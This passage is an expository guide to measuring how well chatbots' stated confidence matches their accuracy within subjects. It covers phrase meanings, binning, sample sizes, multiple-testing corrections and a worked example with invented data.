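Kejriwal also reports that the models' numbers often changed when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. A tester who splits results by language therefore needs a separate table for each language, or differences in vocabulary will look like differences in calibration.

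### Does a phrase keep its meaning between subjects?

Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people took the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was more common. When events were equally common, people took it to mean a higher probability if the consequences were worse, so "possible" deafness sounded more probable than "possible" insomnia. Language models may shift even more. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found, according to Petridis and colleagues, that models assign a phrase a higher number when they believe the statement it is attached to, and that this effect was much larger than in people.

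Models also vary in how they use phrases in their own answers. Liu, Zong and colleagues tested seven models on seven sets of questions, including medicine and law. They measured how often answers using each phrase were correct, and used that accuracy to predict the phrase's accuracy on other questions. The predictions were off by an average of 8 points on new questions from the same set and 18 points on questions from a different set. A phrase's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on each set (average correlation 0.76). A model that chose phrases at random would show the same pattern, because its "fairly certain" answers would be correct as often as its other answers.

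Those results can't show whether the models meant something different by the phrase or misjudged the questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied what models mean by such phrases without using the correct answers. They asked a model the same question several times and treated the share of new responses that didn't contradict its original statement as its internal confidence. They averaged this confidence over the sentences that contained a given phrase.

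Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and found that the meaning of confidence phrases shifted between sets. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. Most models seemed to rank phrases in a fairly consistent order, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when they left out unhedged sentences.

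A model wouldn't always bet on an answer it gives consistently, so this measure is only a rough guide to meaning. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, but they used different prompts and question sets, so we can't subtract one result from the other to find how much of the variation in accuracy came from meaning.

### "Likely" in medicine and in sport

Suppose a chatbot calls 200 medical claims and 200 sports claims "likely", which the tester's table converts to 70%. If 160 of the medical claims and 120 of the sports claims are true, then 280 of the 400 are true, or exactly 70%, so the chatbot is perfectly calibrated overall. But 80% of the medical claims and 60% of the sports claims are true, so 70% is 10 points too low for medicine and 10 points too high for sports.

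The chatbot may have judged both subjects correctly and used "likely" for 80% in medicine and 60% in sport. Or it may have meant 70% every time and been too cautious about medicine and too confident about sport. The words and outcomes are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not settle the question. The tester also needs the chatbot's own number for each claim:

| Measurement | Medicine | Sport |
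|---|---|---|
| Share of "likely" claims that are true | 80% | 60% |
| Chatbot's average number if the meaning shifts | 80% | 60% |
| Chatbot's average number if its judgement is poor | 70% | 70% |

The tester should ask for the numbers in a new conversation that doesn't include the word "likely". Otherwise, the chatbot might just translate the word into a number.

The truth may be a mixture. If $v$ is the table's number for the phrase, $m_T$ the chatbot's average number for claims of type $T$, and $f_T$ the share of those claims that are true, the gap splits into two parts:

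$$v-f_T=\underbrace{(v-m_T)}_{\text{meaning}}+\underbrace{(m_T-f_T)}_{\text{judgement}}$$

If the chatbot's average number for the medical claims is 75%, for example, each part accounts for 5 of the 10 points.

This assumes that the chatbot's numbers reflect its confidence, which they may not. A tester can check the wording separately by supplying the probability. The prompt could say that a treatment worked for 70 of 100 similar patients, or that the home team won 70 of 100 similar matches, and ask for a phrase describing the next case. The tester would repeat this with other frequencies. If the chatbot starts saying "likely" at 75% in medicine but at 55% in sport, it is using the word differently in the two fields, however accurate its own predictions are in either. The number-to-phrase step that Petridis and colleagues used works the same way but does not specify a subject such as medicine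 or sport.

In the radiology study, Wang, Lam and colleagues used the same curve for each phrase regardless of the condition, so radiologists may have seemed overconfident about infection partly because they use "likely" more readily for it. Asking them to give a number with each phrase would show how much of the apparent overconfidence comes from wording.

To find out whether users are misled, the tester also has to ask them what they understood. If they take "likely" to mean 80% in medicine and 60% in sport, they understand the chatbot's claims correctly and the table is wrong. If they take it to mean 70% in both, they are misled whichever explanation is true. The remedy is clearer wording, or numbers next to the words, if the chatbot has good judgement, and better probabilities if it has poor judgement.

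If readers interpret confidence words differently by subject, a tester can use a separate table for each subject. But the numbers have to come from readers, not from the outcomes the tester is scoring. If the tester sets "likely" to 80% in medicine because 80% of the medical claims called "likely" were true, every speaker passes. Someone who says "possibly" about everything would then count as a type-average forecaster without knowing any base rates, because the tester would have supplied them.

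## How much data does a type-relative test need, and how is one run?

Checking every stated probability within every event type can take tens of thousands of questions. With fewer, chance produces gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, and the gaps are larger for forecasters who make more distinctions. A few hundred questions per type are often enough if the tester mainly compares averages, allows for chance and also reports a proper score.

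### How large are the gaps that chance produces?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of $n$ events a probability of $p$. The share that happens varies around $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a probability of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 events and 9.2 with 25. The average gap, ignoring its direction, is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 3.7 and 7.3 points. Halving either one takes four times as many events.

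A test with 20 types and ten bins has 200 cells, so putting 100 events in each would take 20,000 questions, eight times as many as Humanity's Last Exam has. This assumes the forecaster uses all ten bins equally. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, small Qwen2.5 models stated a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 answers, so filling the lower bins would take many more questions.

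Medical researchers have the same problem. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. The simulation made the model perfectly calibrated, but among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

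### Why noise favours trivial forecasters

A forecaster who always gives the same probability fills only one cell per type, so each cell holds more events and the chance error is smaller. Hartline and colleagues note that with $T$ events, this error is roughly $\sqrt{1/T}$ for a constant forecaster and $\sqrt{k/T}$ for an honest forecaster who uses $k$ bins.

The table shows the expected ECE for 20 types of 100 questions each, if half the events in every type happen. The third forecaster spreads its forecasts evenly over 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and each forecast is the correct probability.

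| Forecaster | True error within types | Expected measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0.040 |
| 55% every time | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Ten different values, all correct | 0 | 0.104 |

The best forecaster gets the worst score, behind even a constant that is wrong by 5 points in every type.

Real comparisons can show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics* compares three confidence signals on the 842 questions that had all of them. The models' stated confidence had the best ECE, at 0.037, and consensus among repeated answers had the worst, at 0.070. But consensus had the best Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), because stated confidence mostly stayed near the base rate. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that used all 15 bins equally would have had a measured ECE of about 0.04 on a test of this size.

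### Choosing bins and correcting for bias

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide errors. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, grouping forecasts into bins can only lower the measured error. For one image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed the error was at least twice that.

Researchers therefore often let the amount of data determine the bins:

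- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and uses a formula that gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers.
- *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) includes a version with about $n^{1/3}$ bins, or ten for 1,000 answers.
- *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) adds bins for as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from each bin to the next. This method had the least bias in its simulations, especially with small samples, and *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for language models.

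The first two rules nearly agree for 1,000 answers, but for a type with only 100, the first gives eight bins and the second gives four. Neither rule suits a model that uses only a few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most stated confidences fell on two or three numbers, such as 95 and 100, which left most equal-width bins nearly empty. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, changing from ten bins to 20 moved the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. When a model uses so few numbers, a tester can give each one its own bin.

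Another remedy is to subtract the error that chance is expected to add. If $n_v$ events received probability $v$, making up a share $w_v$ of all events, and a share $f_v$ of them happened, the corrected squared error is

$$\sum_v w_v\left[(v-f_v)^2-\frac{f_v(1-f_v)}{n_v-1}\right].$$

Suppose a forecaster gives 25 events a 70% chance each, and 20 happen. The squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0067, which leaves an estimate of 0.0033. If 18 happen, the estimate is −0.0080. A true squared error can't be negative, but the negative estimates are needed to balance the ones that are too high. Setting the negative ones to zero would bring back the bias.

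Kumar and colleagues prove that the uncorrected estimate needs data in proportion to the number of bins, while the corrected one needs data in proportion to the square root of that number. If 20 types multiply the number of cells by 20, the corrected estimate should need only about 4.5 times as much data. The correction helps estimate the total error, but it doesn't make any single cell's gap more certain.

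Testers can also use one part of the data to find an error and another part to measure it. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to four fifths of the forecasts and check how much it improves the remaining fifth, then repeat this for each fifth. A correction that only fits noise doesn't help on new cases, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true error. In tests on forecasts whose true error was known, most methods that used the same data twice overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of runs, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. The new method typically recovered 84% of the true error, so it tends to be lenient.

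Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the events by forecast, subtract each forecast from its outcome, and multiply each difference by the next one. If the forecaster is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel on average. If the forecasts are 10 percentage points too high throughout some range, neighbouring differences tend to both be negative, so their products tend to be positive. This method also gives, on average, a lower limit on the true error. No method can be accurate for every possible forecaster without further assumptions.

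### Checking only the average, and pooling types

The cheapest test is the weaker condition, which compares only averages within each type. For a calibrated forecaster, the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Forecasts near 0% or 100% add little to this sum, so an informed forecaster is no longer at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions per type, the expected gap is 4.0 points for the forecaster who always says 50% and 3.3 points for the one who uses ten values.

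Riley and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size from the precision the tester needs. Measuring a 70% success rate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 questions per type, or about 6,500 for 20 types. They consider common rules of thumb, such as having at least 100 events and 100 non-events, only a starting point. For a system that is right 95% of the time, that rule would require 2,000 questions per type to get 100 wrong answers.

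Since averages can hide errors, testers should also examine stated values in the largest types or in all types together.

Small types can borrow strength from the others. Suppose a type with 25 questions shows a gap of 12 points with a standard error of 9.2, while the average gap across all types is 4 points. If the true gaps typically differ from that average by about 5 points, the best estimate for the small type is

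$$4+\frac{5^2}{5^2+9.2^2}\,(12-4)\approx 5.8 \text{ points.}$$

If the small type really is an exception, though, this estimate understates its error. Merging several small types into a broader one carries the same risk.

### Testing many types

If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated on all 20 types and a tester checks each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of types. A gap between the forecast and observed rates then has to be about three standard errors from zero, instead of two, to count as significant. Measuring a 70% success rate to within 5 points in each of 20 types would take about 770 questions per type instead of 320.

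How strict the correction should be depends on the claim. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying that a model performs adequately on certain groups from flagging groups where it may not. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they require limits that hold for all groups at once for certificates, but limit only the expected share of false flags when flagging. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, using data on 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. The method flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, while keeping the expected share of false flags to 10%.

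The standard way to limit false flags is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position times $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of false flags. The tester then flags every type up to that position. The guarantee in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) assumes that the groups don't overlap. For certificates on overlapping groups, Cherian and Candès repeatedly resample the data and record the largest deviation across all groups.

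*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether each group's gap exceeds a permitted size. Testing for a gap of exactly zero is less useful, because no real system is perfectly calibrated and a large enough sample would flag every type. One of the paper's simulations divides 1,000 observations among 26 groups, or about 38 each. With 38 observations, the standard error of a 70% frequency is more than 7 points, so a calibration audit with groups of that size would detect only large violations.

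A tester who reports only the worst type also has to allow for that type's size. *Measuring multi-calibration* tested predictions of whether 134,094 Californian households had a tablet computer. Recalibration improved the predictions, but the largest raw error in any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53, because the errors in the smallest groups were mostly noise. When each group's error was divided by its expected noise and put on a common scale, recalibration reduced the largest error from 0.057 to 0.017.

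Building a forecaster that passes the test also takes more data when the list of types is long. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if the list is fixed, halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data, the same as for plain calibration. If the list may grow as the permitted error shrinks, halving the error can take about eight times as much.

### Planning a complete test

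Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot's confidence in its own answers can be trusted across subjects. All the data in this example are invented. Before seeing any answers, the tester publishes most of the plan and gives the rest to a third party:

1. **Types.** The test covers five subjects, and the tester labels every question before the chatbot sees it. The developer learns about history, biology and contract law in advance, but not about drug doses and local politics.
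2. **Questions.** Each type has 800 open-ended questions, 400 for the test and 400 for setting the comparison forecasts. To avoid an artificial 50% base rate, the tester replaced all pairs of statements and negations with questions such as "Which year did the law take effect?"
3. **Confidence.** The chatbot gets each question in a new conversation and states an answer and a number from 0 to 100. The plan fixes the exact wording and says how to score missing numbers and refusals.
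4. **Comparison forecasters.** One always states the chatbot's overall accuracy on the comparison questions, and the other states its accuracy for the type.
5. **Analysis.** The permitted gap between average confidence and accuracy is 5 points. The tester will certify a type only if an interval corrected for all five types lies within that limit. Flags will follow the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit. The main score is the Brier score.

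Fixing the wording matters because different wordings can give different results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics* asked the Qwen2.5 models for a number, a confidence label and a decision to answer or pass. The correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, models passed 27% of the time even after stating at least 90% confidence.

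The researchers also set five hypotheses, and the rules for judging them, in advance. Two failed, one had partial support and one had none. They called the fifth untestable because their plan required at least three confidence labels and one model had used essentially two. Someone testing calibration by event type can similarly set a minimum number of questions for each type.

The comparison forecasters need their own questions because a forecaster set to the test's exact accuracy would have a gap of zero by construction. With 400 comparison questions per type, errors in the estimated type averages add only about 0.0005 to the expected Brier score. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes the comparison questions gave the same accuracies as the test.

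### Reading the results by type

The chatbot states only 30%, 60% or 90%. A positive gap means it was overconfident. Each interval has 99% confidence, so all five should contain the true gaps with about 95% confidence.

| Event type | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points (interval) | Brier, chatbot | Brier, type average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 90% | 88.5% | −1.5 (−5.4 to 2.4) | 0.090 | 0.090 |
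| Biology | 80% | 79.5% | −0.5 (−5.7 to 4.7) | 0.166 | 0.160 |
| Contract law | 60% | 60.0% | 0.0 (−6.5 to 6.5) | 0.258 | 0.240 |
| Drug doses (held back) | 60% | 70.5% | 10.5 (3.9 to 17.1) | 0.275 | 0.240 |
| Local politics (held back) | 30% | 48.0% | 18.0 (11.8 to 24.2) | 0.264 | 0.210 |

The tester can't certify any type, because every interval extends beyond 5 points in at least one direction. Certifying contract law would have required about 690 questions, even with an observed gap of zero. History comes closest despite having only 40 wrong answers, because outcomes vary less when accuracy is high.

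The test flags both held-back types. For a gap larger than 5 points, local politics has a p-value far below 0.001, which is under the limit of 0.01 for the smallest p-value. Drug doses has a p-value of 0.016, which is under the limit of 0.02 for the second smallest. The Bonferroni correction would have used a limit of 0.01 for both, so it would have flagged only local politics.

The developer may have adjusted the chatbot's confidence to suit the three announced types. Difficulty alone can't explain the difference, since the chatbot is equally accurate on contract law and drug doses but has gaps of 0 and 10.5 points. But with only two held-back types, we can't rule out that these subjects are unusual in some other way.

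The average gap for contract law hides a serious problem, because the chatbot is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 30%, and the two errors cancel. It was right on 84 (70%) of the 120 answers to which it gave a probability of 90%, 96 (60%) of the 160 it gave 60%, and 60 (50%) of the 120 it gave 30%.

### Better than a constant, worse than type averages

The next table compares the forecasters on all 2,000 answers.

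| Source of the confidence | Plain ECE | ECE within types | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "64%" every time | 0.000 | 0.168 | 0.230 |
| The chatbot | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.210 |
| Accuracy for each type | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.188 |

A perfectly calibrated chatbot with the same confidence values would have a within-type ECE of about 0.025 by chance, so most of the 0.113 is real miscalibration. The chatbot's Brier score is 0.020 better than the constant's (95% interval 0.011 to 0.029) and 0.022 worse than the type averages' (95% interval 0.014 to 0.031). These intervals come from the differences between scores on the same answers, which makes the comparison more precise. If the second interval had included zero, the tester couldn't have said whether the chatbot or the type averages were better.

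The chatbot beats the constant because it is more confident on easier subjects. Its average confidence falls from 88.5% on history to 48% on local politics, although its accuracy falls further, from 90% to 30%. This is no evidence that the chatbot can tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a subject, because a forecaster who only recognised the subject could do as well.

The chatbot could score worse than the type averages and still have some information about individual answers. To check, the tester replaces each stated probability with the observed accuracy for that probability and type. The Brier score falls from 0.210 to 0.185, slightly better than the 0.188 for type averages. Chance explains only about 0.001 of that advantage, so the chatbot has a little information about individual answers, but its miscalibration raises its Brier score far more than this information lowers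 it.

A user who knows the accuracy for each subject therefore does better relying on that than on the chatbot's confidence, while a user who knows only the overall accuracy does better with the chatbot's confidence. The developer could remove most of the disadvantage by correcting the confidence separately for each type, but getting much below 0.185 would require a better way to recognise wrong answers. Once the developer has seen the results for drug doses and local politics, the tester needs new held-back types for the next version.
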